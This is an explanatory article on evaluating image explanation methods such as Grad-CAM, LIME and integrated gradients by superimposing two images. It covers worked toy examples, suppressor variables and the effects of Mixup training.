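# Testing Image Explanation Methods on Superimposed Images

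## What the test is and why clean images are not enough

An image explanation method is meant to show which part of a picture made a classifier choose its answer. Researchers have proposed many such methods, but choosing between them is hard because, for an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the classifier really used. Testing them on superimposed images is one attempt to get around this. The tester adds two pictures together pixel by pixel, gives the sum to the classifier, and checks whether the explanation points to the picture that drove the answer. With two objects in the frame and one answer from the classifier, the tester can spot some wrong explanations that would go unnoticed on a picture of a single object.

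### Classifiers and explanations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel brightness values and returns a list of scores, one for each class it can recognise. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the input as $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ and the output as $S(x) = [S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)]$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, Google's Inception network gives one photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The predicted class is therefore "electric guitar", although the guitar in the photograph is acoustic.

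An explanation concerns one input and usually one class. For the guitar photograph, LIME explained each of the three classes separately, keeping the patches that counted in favour of the class and greying out the rest. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network confused the two instruments.

Other methods, called attribution methods, give each pixel $i$ a score $R_i^c$ for its contribution to the output $S_c$. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the class score and blue for pixels that lower it. The most direct way to get such a score is to set one pixel to zero, run the classifier again and record how far $S_c$ falls. Some explanations are instead masks (arrays of values between 0 and 1 that keep some pixels and remove others) or new images that a second network generates.

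An explanation can be good in two senses that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They write about language models, but the same definitions apply to image models. Either property can occur without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce text that reads well but may have no connection to how the model being explained reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

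Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this. First, people cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Second, explanations should not be judged against the correct label, because they should work for mistaken predictions too. A classifier that takes a 7 for a 1 has still used something in the picture, and a faithful explanation would show what. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and proposes giving a description of a model credit in proportion to how many of its predictions about the model's behaviour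 come true.

### Why a clean digit is a weak test

Much of the early testing used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels with the digit in the middle. Background pixels have the value 0 and full ink is 255, which papers commonly display as a white digit on black.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clean image of a 3, and the explanation highlights the 3. This is weak evidence that the explanation method works, because almost any procedure that reacts to the image would produce the same result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, could yield a map that highlights the digit and looks correct.

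Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several explanation methods with an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. On photographs, the edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the explanations. They then randomly shuffled the training labels in MNIST and trained networks until accuracy on the training images passed 95%. These networks could only memorise the random labels and did no better than guessing on new digits, so they had no knowledge of digit shapes for an explanation to reveal.

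Shuffling the labels changed the maps, mostly by changing which scores were positive and which were negative, but the maps for a test image of a 0 still showed the digit's outline. This was clearest for two attribution methods, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

For gradient × input the reason is a matter of arithmetic. The method scores pixel $i$ as

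$$R_i^c = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i},$$

the pixel's value times the rate at which the class score changes with that pixel. Where the background is 0, the product is 0 whatever the network has learned. Only the strokes can light up, so the map has the shape of the digit before the classifier contributes anything. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and a baseline value instead, and since the usual baseline is also 0, the same thing happens.

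Researchers disagree about how much the methods are to blame. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation fails their checks because its maps barely change when random weights replace the trained ones. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes them back through the network. Yona and Greenfeld answered that the choice of images had confounded the result. If the right map for a trained network and the natural map for a random network both highlight the digit, their similarity is not evidence against the method.

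Yona and Greenfeld added a random rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, so the two networks had different correct answers for the same image. Each reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. They used only a handful of simple tasks and judged the maps by eye, so the result does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable in general. It does show that adding a second object can reveal differences between explanations that look the same on a clean digit.

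### When a map looks wrong

When the explanation of a clean image looks strange, we also can't tell whether the method misrepresented a sensible classifier or the classifier really relies on something strange. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls this a central impediment to designing attribution methods, and credits the point to earlier work by Sundararajan and colleagues.

Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a handwritten 0. Integrated gradients assigned high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while a method that removes one pixel at a time did not, and its map was more scattered. (The background was presumably not coded as 0, or the multiplication described above would have blanked it.) The first map has intuitive appeal, because a hole in the middle is a good reason to call something a zero. Ancona and colleagues tested both maps by deleting pixels in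 the order each map ranked them and measuring the class score. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the scattered map picked out those with the larger effect. After that, integrated gradients did better.

So the tidier map was not simply the more faithful one. Ancona and colleagues think that one method finds pixels that matter individually, while the other finds pixels that matter together. They also note that people favour explanations close to what they expected to see, which had made the tidy map attractive.

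### Making a mixture

Superimposing two images puts a competing object into the frame without training a new classifier. If $a$ and $b$ are two images of the same size, the mixture is

$$x = w_1 \cdot a + w_2 \cdot b,$$

where the mixing weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ multiply every pixel of their component before the addition. With pixel values between 0 and 1, weights that sum to 1 keep the mixture in the same range. The procedure then runs as follows:

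1. Choose two images, normally from different classes.
2. Choose the mixing weights, for instance 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.7 and 0.3.
3. Add the weighted images.
4. Give the mixture to the classifier and note the predicted class.
5. Run the explanation method on the mixture for that class.
6. Compare the explanation with the two components, which the experimenter still has separately.

When a 0 and a 7 are superimposed, each with weight 0.5, the diagonal of the 7 cuts across the ring of the 0 because both digits sit in the middle of the frame. The strokes appear grey, at half their original brightness, except for a few bright spots where two full-brightness strokes cross. If the classifier predicts 0, an explanation confined to the ring fits that prediction. An explanation that traces every stroke of both digits is what an edge detector would return, and it doesn't show why the classifier chose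 0 over 7. On a clean 0, the two explanations would be identical because the ring is the only stroke.

If the classifier predicts 0 but the explanation shows only the 7, this does not tell us whether the method is at fault or part of the 7 really raised the score for 0. The classifier may also predict a digit that neither component shows, such as 8 or 9. The predicted class alone therefore does not establish which component was decisive, meaning the one the classifier needed to reach its answer.

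Unequal weights bring back part of the weakness of clean images, because a method can look right by tracing the brightest strokes. At 0.7 and 0.3, the first digit is more than twice as bright as the second, so a map that merely follows brightness will favour it. The classifier will probably favour it too. Equal weights remove that clue but make the inputs hard for the classifier and for people.

The study that used mixtures most directly is by Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli (2023), in *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization*, a preprint that introduced an explanation method called PIQ. PIQ is a trained explainer, meaning a second network that learns to produce explanations of a fixed classifier. The study drew its mixtures from three datasets:

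- **MNIST**, the digits described above.
- **FashionMNIST**, 70,000 greyscale pictures of products from the online shop Zalando. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, gave it the same image size, file format and number of classes as MNIST so that it could replace the digits directly. The ten classes include trousers, coats, bags and ankle boots.
- **Quickdraw**, line drawings from an online game in which, as *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) describes, players have less than 20 seconds to draw a given object. The full set has hundreds of classes. Paissan and colleagues used ten that *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) had selected earlier: ant, apple, banana, carrot, cat, cow, dog, frog, grapes and lion.

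Paissan and colleagues trained the same small network design on each dataset. On clean images, the networks correctly classified 99.5% of digits, 92.5% of clothing items and 87.0% of drawings, so they got about one drawing in eight wrong even before any mixing. The researchers then overlaid digits on digits, clothing on clothing, digits on a clothing background, and drawings on drawings. They weighted the two drawings equally in one version and 0.7 to 0.3 in the other. They don't give weights for the other mixtures, but they describe the digit pairs and clothing pairs as balanced and the digits on clothing as imbalanced.

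PIQ and the classifiers learned only from clean images, so a mixture is unlike anything in their training data. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that they may behave differently on mixtures than on the ordinary images people want explained.

This test and similar tests have produced several kinds of evidence. Paissan and colleagues printed explanations from six methods side by side and asked groups of 16 to 23 people to rate explanations of mixtures from 1 to 5. They also computed automatic scores, some by running the classifier on the explanation, but used clean images for these. Other researchers have built images for which the right answer is partly or wholly known in advance, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their added shapes. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses grids of images in a setting where certain regions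 cannot influence the output, so any importance a method assigns to them is an error.

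## When one component can be called decisive

To mark an explanation right or wrong, the tester has to know which of the two pictures the classifier needed. Paissan and colleagues assumed it was the one matching the predicted class. The tester can check this by running the classifier on each picture separately.

### Removing, reweighting and sharing out

The simplest check is to take one component away and run the classifier again. Write $\hat c(x)$ for the predicted class of an input $x$. Component $a$ is decisive in the mixture $w_1 a + w_2 b$ if

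$$\hat c(w_2 b) \neq \hat c(w_1 a + w_2 b),$$

and the test for $b$ is the same with the two exchanged. The component that stays keeps its reduced brightness, so the removal is the only change. Each component gets its own yes or no, and the result can be yes for both or no for both. Two different handwritten 3s would probably give a double no, since either is enough for the answer "3".

The score that Paissan and colleagues call faithfulness is also a removal test, but they subtract the explanation instead of the component and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. In their example of two overlapping digits, subtracting an explanation that perfectly recovers the right digit should leave that class with a low probability.

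Removal doesn't show how close the decision was. For that, the tester can vary the weights, running the classifier on

$$x(w) = w\,a + (1-w)\,b$$

for values of $w$ between 0 and 1 and noting the value $w^*$ at which the predicted class changes. If the mixture under test has $w = 0.7$ and the change comes at 0.5, the result has some room to spare. If it comes at 0.69, a slightly dimmer $a$ would have lost.

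A further option is to divide the class score between the components with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the score of the predicted class when only the components in the set $S$ are present. The share of $a$ is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big].$$

The share of $a$ is the average of what it adds to a blank image and what it adds when $b$ is already there. Martin and Haufe (2026) write out the same average for two features in *cc-Shapley*, but apply it to the expected value of a target instead of a classifier's score. The two shares always add up to the score of the mixture minus the score of the blank image. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, but two components need only four runs of the classifier.

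### A worked example with three pixels

Take images of three pixels and a classifier with two classes, A and B. The clean example of class A is $a = (1, 1, 0)$ and the clean example of class B is $b = (0, 1, 1)$. The scores are

$$S_A = 2x_1 - x_3, \qquad S_B = -x_1 + 2x_3.$$

With mixing weights 0.7 and 0.3, the four inputs give these results:

| Input | Pixels | $S_A$ | $S_B$ | Predicted class |
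|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | (0.7, 1.0, 0.3) | 1.1 | −0.1 | A |
| Without $a$ | (0, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.6 | B |
| Without $b$ | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 1.4 | −0.7 | A |
| Blank | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | tie |

Removing $a$ changes the class and removing $b$ does not, so $a$ is decisive and $b$ is not. For other weights the scores are $S_A = 3w - 1$ and $S_B = 2 - 3w$, which cross at $w^* = 0.5$. The Shapley shares of $S_A$ are

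$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1.4 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.1 + 0.3) = 1.4, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac12(-0.3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.1 - 1.4) = -0.3.$$

They sum to 1.1, as they should. So $b$ worked slightly against the answer.

The methods agree this closely partly because the classifier is linear. Component $a$ adds 1.4 to $S_A$ whether or not $b$ is present, so the two halves of its Shapley share are equal. In a deep network, the amount $a$ adds may depend on whether $b$ is present.

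The middle pixel is the brightest in the mixture because both components have ink there, but it contributes nothing to either score. Gradient × input gives the map (1.4, 0, −0.3), whereas a map that followed brightness would rank the middle pixel first. Even an explanation that traced $a$ exactly would pick the right component but highlight two pixels when only one of them mattered. A tester who only checked which component the explanation resembles would miss this error.

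At weights of 0.5 and 0.5, both scores are 0.5. Unless the software breaks the tie, there is no predicted class, so the removal test has nothing to compare with. The Shapley value still gives $a$ 1.0 of $S_A$ and $b$ −0.5, so a positive share of one class score doesn't make a component decisive. The choice of class depends on the gap between the scores, so it makes more sense to divide $S_A - S_B$ between the components. At equal weights, their shares of that gap are 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel out. Equal weights remove the brightness clue, but they also tend to produce the smallest gaps between the scores.

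### Where the idea breaks down

Suppose we add a third class, C, with the score $S_C = 1.2x_2$. The classifier still gets both clean images right, since each scores 2 for its own class and 1.2 for C. But the 0.7/0.3 mixture now scores 1.2 for C and only 1.1 for A, so the predicted class matches neither component. Removing $a$ gives B and removing $b$ gives A, so both components are decisive by the removal test, although neither is a picture of a C. The bright spot where they overlap produces the prediction. As the weight $w$ increases, the predicted class is B up to about $w = 0.27$, C from there to about 0.73, and A above that. A tester could reasonably discard such mixtures or report them separately, but it makes no sense to grade their explanations by whether they show "the right picture".

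Some predictions depend on both components even without such an accident. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes a classification task in which every image contains two block shapes, a T and an L, each either added to a noisy background or subtracted from it. The image belongs to one class if both shapes have the same sign and to the other if the signs differ. The class cannot be determined from either shape alone. Removing one shape leaves an image that belongs to neither class, so the classifier's output is of little use for deciding which shape mattered.

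When a score depends on two components jointly, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, which hides the joint dependence. If the score is 1 when both components are present and 0 otherwise, each gets ½. Each would also get ½ if it added 0.5 independently of the other. The Shapley value averages what a component adds alone and what it adds when the other is present. These two amounts are 0 and 1 in the first case and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so they are worth reporting separately.

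Testing features only one at a time has the opposite fault, since it can miss joint dependence altogether. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent random features, $Y = X_1 \cdot X_2$. They let the features be 0 or 1, which is a mistake because a single 0 already determines the product. The example works if each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, because one feature alone then gives no information about the product, while both together determine it.

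Shared pixels cause a different difficulty because the classifier receives only the sum of the components' values. In the mixture above, the middle pixel has the value 1.0, of which 0.7 came from $a$ and 0.3 from $b$, but the classifier would behave identically if those proportions were reversed. When the Shapley value divides $S_C$ into 0.84 for $a$ and 0.36 for $b$, that split comes from the experimenter's mixing weights and corresponds to nothing inside the classifier.

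A mask can't divide the middle pixel between $a$ and $b$ either. A mask of zeros and ones that outlines $a$ keeps the whole pixel, including the part that belongs to $b$. The mask (1, 0.7, 0) turns the mixture back into $0.7a$, but readers would take the 0.7 to mean that the middle pixel is less important than the first. This matters for real tests because PIQ's explanations of digits and drawings are the input multiplied by a mask. Subtracting such an explanation removes some of the other picture wherever the strokes cross.

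### Pixels that only cancel noise

So far an input that the classifier relies on has also been evidence for or against a class. The two can come apart, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed for brain recordings. In their simplest case one channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the disturbance. In symbols,

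$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $z$ is the signal and $\eta$ is the noise. A linear classifier with weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ (its own weights, unrelated to the mixing weights) computes

$$u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2 = u_1 z + (u_1 + u_2)\,\eta.$$

The noise disappears only if $u_2 = -u_1$. Setting $u_1 = 1$ gives the weights $(1, -1)$, which recover $z$ exactly. The second channel contains no signal, yet its weight has the same magnitude as the first channel's. It is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model cancel noise in other features.

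In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The second channel has effectively no correlation with the class (0.04), but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues worried that a surgeon who took large weights as a guide to where a brain function is located might cut in the wrong place.

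A suppressor can also be decisive under the removal test. Let the signal be $z = 1$, for class +1, and let the noise be $\eta = -1.5$. Then $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = -1.5$, and the score $x_1 - x_2$ is 1, which gives the correct class. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the class, while setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 1.5 and leaves the class unchanged. The test therefore identifies $x_2$ as decisive, even though it contains only noise and $x_1$ is the only channel with any information about the class. Shapley shares, with absent features set to zero, also favor $x_2$, giving −0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

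Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common this is. They let the noise in the two features have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, so that the best weights are proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right),$$

and derived what each of a range of methods would return. Whenever $c$ is not zero, the suppressor gets credit from the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP (a family of Shapley-based methods) and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision. It also gets credit from pixel flipping, a removal test that many researchers use to grade the other methods. The methods that give it exactly zero all use statistics of the training data as well as the model.

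Whether crediting $x_2$ is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. By that standard, all of these methods produce false positives. But the classifier did use $x_2$, so a faithful account of its calculation can't leave the feature out. Here "decisive" refers to what the classifier needed, so a suppressor can qualify. The mistake is to then treat the highlighted region as evidence of the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may change the model's output without affecting the real-world condition that the model predicts.

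Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tried to recover the signal itself. They point out that the classifier's weights have to be at right angles to the noise, so the noise largely determines their direction. Multiplying weights by inputs doesn't help, because in the two-channel case it gives the map $(z + \eta, -\eta)$. The noise cancels when the entries are added up but is plainly visible in each one. Their remedy is to estimate from data how each input varies with the output $y$:

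$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{\operatorname{var}[y]}.$$

This gives (1, 0) for the two channels, which correctly locates the signal in the first. PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply the idea neuron by neuron, with separate patterns for positive and negative activity. In the higher layers of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, the learned patterns captured the signal far better than the weights, which did little better than random directions.

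*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) notes that PatternNet and PatternAttribution have since shown weaknesses on non-linear problems with suppressors. Its own method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output around one input, then computes the pattern for that linear model. Fitting to the true label instead would explain the task rather than the classifier. In a toy problem where the class depends on two signals jointly, PatternLocal gives a pure noise feature almost no credit, while LIME and the gradient give it a good deal. The method needs representative training data with enough examples near the input.

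Mixtures can contain the same structure. In the three-pixel example, the middle pixel holds 0.7 from $a$ plus 0.3 from $b$, and the third pixel holds the same 0.3 from $b$ alone. A classifier that could not see the first pixel could still measure how strongly $a$ is present by subtracting the third pixel from the middle one. An explanation of the answer "A" would then correctly highlight the third pixel, which belongs only to $b$, and a tester checking whether the explanation shows the right picture would mark it wrong.

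The classifier in the worked example also gives the third pixel a negative weight in $S_A$, but in this case because ink there is evidence for class B. Both cases would produce the same blue pixel on a heatmap.

How often this happens in practice depends on the training data. Learning to subtract a second digit would do little to improve the performance of a network trained on clean digits against black. Photographs offer more opportunity, and Clark, Wilming and Haufe suggest that a model might use background pixels to judge the general lighting and correct the object's brightness. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about a translucent watermark that covers part of an object, although the attribution they measured depended far more on whether a watermark was visible than on its role in training.

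### Mixtures as unfamiliar inputs

The classifier was trained only on clean images, so its output for a mixture may be an accident of how it extrapolates. The checks described above have the same problem, since they also run the classifier on dimmed components and, for the Shapley value, on a blank image. A network must give some class its highest score even for a black square. If that class is "1", then "1" has the highest score before either component is added.

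The objection is weaker when the question is what the classifier used. A trained network is a fixed function that calculates its answer in the same way for strange and familiar inputs, so an explanation method that claims to describe the calculation should be able to do so for both. The objection does cast doubt on whether results from mixtures apply to ordinary images.

Failures on mixtures are hardest to attribute for trained explainers such as PIQ, because the explainer and the classifier are both extrapolating and either network could be the cause.

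Mixtures also differ in how far they depart from the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs without watermarks, then tested them on images half of which had a translucent watermark. Performance fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A faint overlay in one part of the image evidently has little effect on the classifier's performance. Two digits at equal strength in the same spot are a much larger departure, and unequal weights such as 0.7 and 0.3 presumably fall in between.

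### Training on mixtures

The natural remedy is to train the model on mixtures so that they become familiar. Mixup, a standard technique for improving accuracy in image classification, does this. It blends two training images in a random proportion and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% cat image and 30% dog image gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog".

In *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023, revised 2025), Won, Bae and Kim examined how training on mixed images affects explanations. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained using Mixup and four related techniques, some of which cut and paste image regions instead of blending images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet, and produced the explanation maps with five attribution methods.

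To measure faithfulness, Won and colleagues deleted patches of each image, starting with those the map ranked as least important, and tracked the network's score for the class. If the map is good, the score should stay high through many deletions. But networks trained on mixed images withstand any kind of deletion better, which would make their maps look more faithful than they are. To correct for this, they repeated the deletion in random order and subtracted that score curve from the first, leaving only the benefit of following the map.

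By this measure Mixup made things worse, lowering the average over the five methods from 27.5 to 12.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 52.1 to 49.8 on ImageNet, while the networks' accuracy rose by about one percentage point or less. Maps for ImageNet also became less concentrated on the object, with the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box around it falling from 0.56 to 0.49. Among the other techniques, RecursiveMix was an exception, scoring slightly higher than ordinary training for faithfulness on ImageNet, though the difference could be due to chance.

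The next experiment tested the two parts of Mixup separately. One set of networks was trained on blended images, each with only the label of its stronger component, and another on clean images with blended labels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| Blended images, single label | 19.0 | 51.1 |
| Clean images, blended labels | 13.4 | 45.7 |
| Mixup (both) | 12.2 | 49.8 |

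Blended labels accounted for more of the drop in scores on both datasets. Softening the labels of unmixed images also lowered the scores, and more softening lowered them further. Part of this drop may come from the measure, which depends on how high the network's output is. A network trained on soft labels gives less confident answers, which leaves less room between the two curves.

For a test on mixtures, training on blended images with a single label seems to have the smaller downside, at least on ImageNet. But Won and colleagues measured explanations of ordinary photographs, so we can't tell from their results whether this training would make explanations of mixtures better or worse. It would also make the network more likely to learn the subtraction described earlier, because the weaker picture becomes the kind of noise that a suppressor helps to cancel. And the retrained network is a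 different classifier, so testing it doesn't check explanations of the original.

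## How the compared explanation methods work

Paissan and colleagues compared PIQ, which they posted as a preprint in March 2023, with five methods from 2016 to 2022: Grad-CAM, LIME, VIBI, FLINT and L2I. Grad-CAM and LIME can explain a finished classifier straight away. VIBI, FLINT, L2I and PIQ are trained explainers, which first require training a second network for each classifier.

The methods differ in the smallest thing they can single out and in where the predicted class enters the calculation:

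| Method | Smallest unit | Where the predicted class enters |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One cell of a coarse grid | The method differentiates that class's score |
| LIME | A region of similar neighbouring pixels | The method models that class's probability |
| VIBI | A square patch, 4×4 pixels in the original digit experiment | Only in training, as part of the target |
| FLINT | A learned visual feature, such as a diagonal stroke | It sets the weights that rank the features |
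| L2I | One of 100 image-sized templates | It sets the weights that rank the templates |
| PIQ | One pixel of a mask, drawn from a 4×4 grid of codes | It determines which codes are available |

The unit matters because a method that works in large blocks can't trace one stroke where it crosses another. The class matters because the picture contains both components, so a method that doesn't use the class when it explains a mixture can favour the right component only if it has learned to predict the classifier's choice.

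### The classifier they explain

The network for digits, clothing and drawings is small. Its first two layers are convolutions, which slide 3×3 filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The filters don't extend past the edges, so the grid shrinks from 28×28 to 26×26 and then 24×24. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2×2 square, leaving 12×12. A second block of the same kind reduces the grid to 10×10, 8×8 and then 4×4.

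At that point the network has 128 feature maps, each a 4×4 grid showing where one learned pattern appears. Two more layers turn these 2,048 numbers into ten class scores.

The layer sizes that Paissan and colleagues list imply that each of the 16 grid positions depends on a 16×16 block of the input, and that neighbouring blocks start only four pixels apart. When two digits overlap in the middle of the frame, almost every block will contain ink from both. A method that starts from these feature maps therefore uses values in which the classifier has already combined the two digits.

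### Grad-CAM: weighting the feature maps

A feature map shows where a pattern appears, but not whether the pattern counts for or against a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the gradient to fill this gap. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The importance of map $k$ for class $c$ is the average rate at which the class score rises with the values in that map:

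$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its importance, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$M^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Enlarging $M^c$ to the size of the input gives the heatmap. $M^c$ depends on the class through $S_c$, so the same image yields a different map for each class.

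Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals because these probably belong to other objects in the image. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the requested class. In their main illustration, a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" and "boxer", whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for the first label and only the dog for the second. Tests on superimposed images check for this behaviour, but the animals in this photograph were in different parts of the frame.

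The method works less well where the digits overlap. Suppose one feature map responds to curves and has importance 0.5 for the class 0, while another responds to diagonals and has importance −0.4. A cell with only a curve of strength 2 gets a value of 1.0, and a cell with only a diagonal of strength 3 gets −1.2, which the method sets to zero. Where the ring of a 0 crosses the diagonal of a 7, the total is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is also set to zero. The heatmap then shows a gap in the ring at the crossing, even though the curve there raised the score for 0.

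The averaging also discards information that this classifier uses. Its later layers have a separate weight for every position, so a horizontal stroke near the top can favour 7 while the same stroke near the bottom favours 2. Averaging over positions may cancel the two effects and leave the feature map with almost no importance for either class. This can't happen in networks that average each feature map before a linear final layer. For those networks, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, Class Activation Mapping.

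The resolution of a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on the layer used. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, which gives a 14×14 grid in the large photograph networks they tested. In the small network, that layer gives an 8×8 grid before pooling and a 4×4 grid after it. Each cell of the 4×4 grid becomes a 7×7-pixel square in the heatmap, wider than a typical pen stroke, while each cell of the 8×8 grid becomes a square 3.5 pixels wide. Paissan and colleagues used the original Grad-CAM code but don't name the layer.

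Enlarging the grid also puts the highlights slightly in the wrong place. The top-left cell of the 4×4 grid depends on the top-left 16×16 block of pixels, whose centre is 8 pixels from the top and left edges, but the heatmap shows the cell as a square centred 3.5 pixels from those edges. Highlights near the border therefore appear closer to the edge than the ink that caused them, and using the 8×8 grid does not remove this shift. A shift of a few pixels does not matter on a photograph, but on a 28×28 image it can move a highlight from one digit's stroke to the other's.

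### LIME: switching regions on and off

LIME does not look inside the classifier. It changes the image, records how the output responds and summarises the responses with a simple model. The original paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, leaves several choices open, and Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out what the standard software does by default:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness.
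2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being switched off, which means that its average colour replaces its pixels.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class under study.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels were on.
5. Display the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

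In symbols, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is on in copy $i$ and 0 if it is off, and let $f(x_i)$ be the class probability for that copy. LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The weight $\pi_i$ makes copies closer to the original count for more. With the default settings, a copy with half its superpixels on has about half the weight of the unaltered image.

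Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. If every copy counts equally, the result is simple:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0].$$

A superpixel's coefficient in LIME is the average probability with that superpixel on minus the average with it off, where all the other superpixels are randomly on or off. This resembles the removal test for decisive components, except that LIME removes patches of the mixture instead of one of the two pictures.

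LIME divides the image into superpixels using only brightness and colour, not the classifier. In an equal mixture, one superpixel can easily contain ink from both digits, and LIME then has to keep or drop them together. Unequal weights make the digits differ in brightness, which the segmentation can use to separate them. If the segmentation produces only a few superpixels, the top five may cover nearly all the ink, which may be why LIME mostly reproduced the whole mixture in Paissan and colleagues' comparison. They used the original code but don't report its settings.

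The replacement colour can even reverse the result. In the earlier three-pixel example, the mixture was (0.7, 1.0, 0.3) and the score for class A was $2x_1 - x_3$. Suppose LIME explains this score and treats the second and third pixels as one superpixel.

- **Black replacement:** switching the superpixel off changes the third pixel from 0.3 to 0 and raises the score by 0.3. The coefficient is −0.3, so the region counts against A.
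- **Average replacement:** both pixels become 0.65. The third pixel gets brighter, the score falls by 0.35 and the coefficient is +0.35, so the region counts in favour of A.

The classifier and the mixture are the same in both cases. The default setting also has a problem with superpixels of perfectly uniform brightness. Replacing such a superpixel with its own average changes nothing, so its true coefficient is zero even if the classifier depends on it completely.

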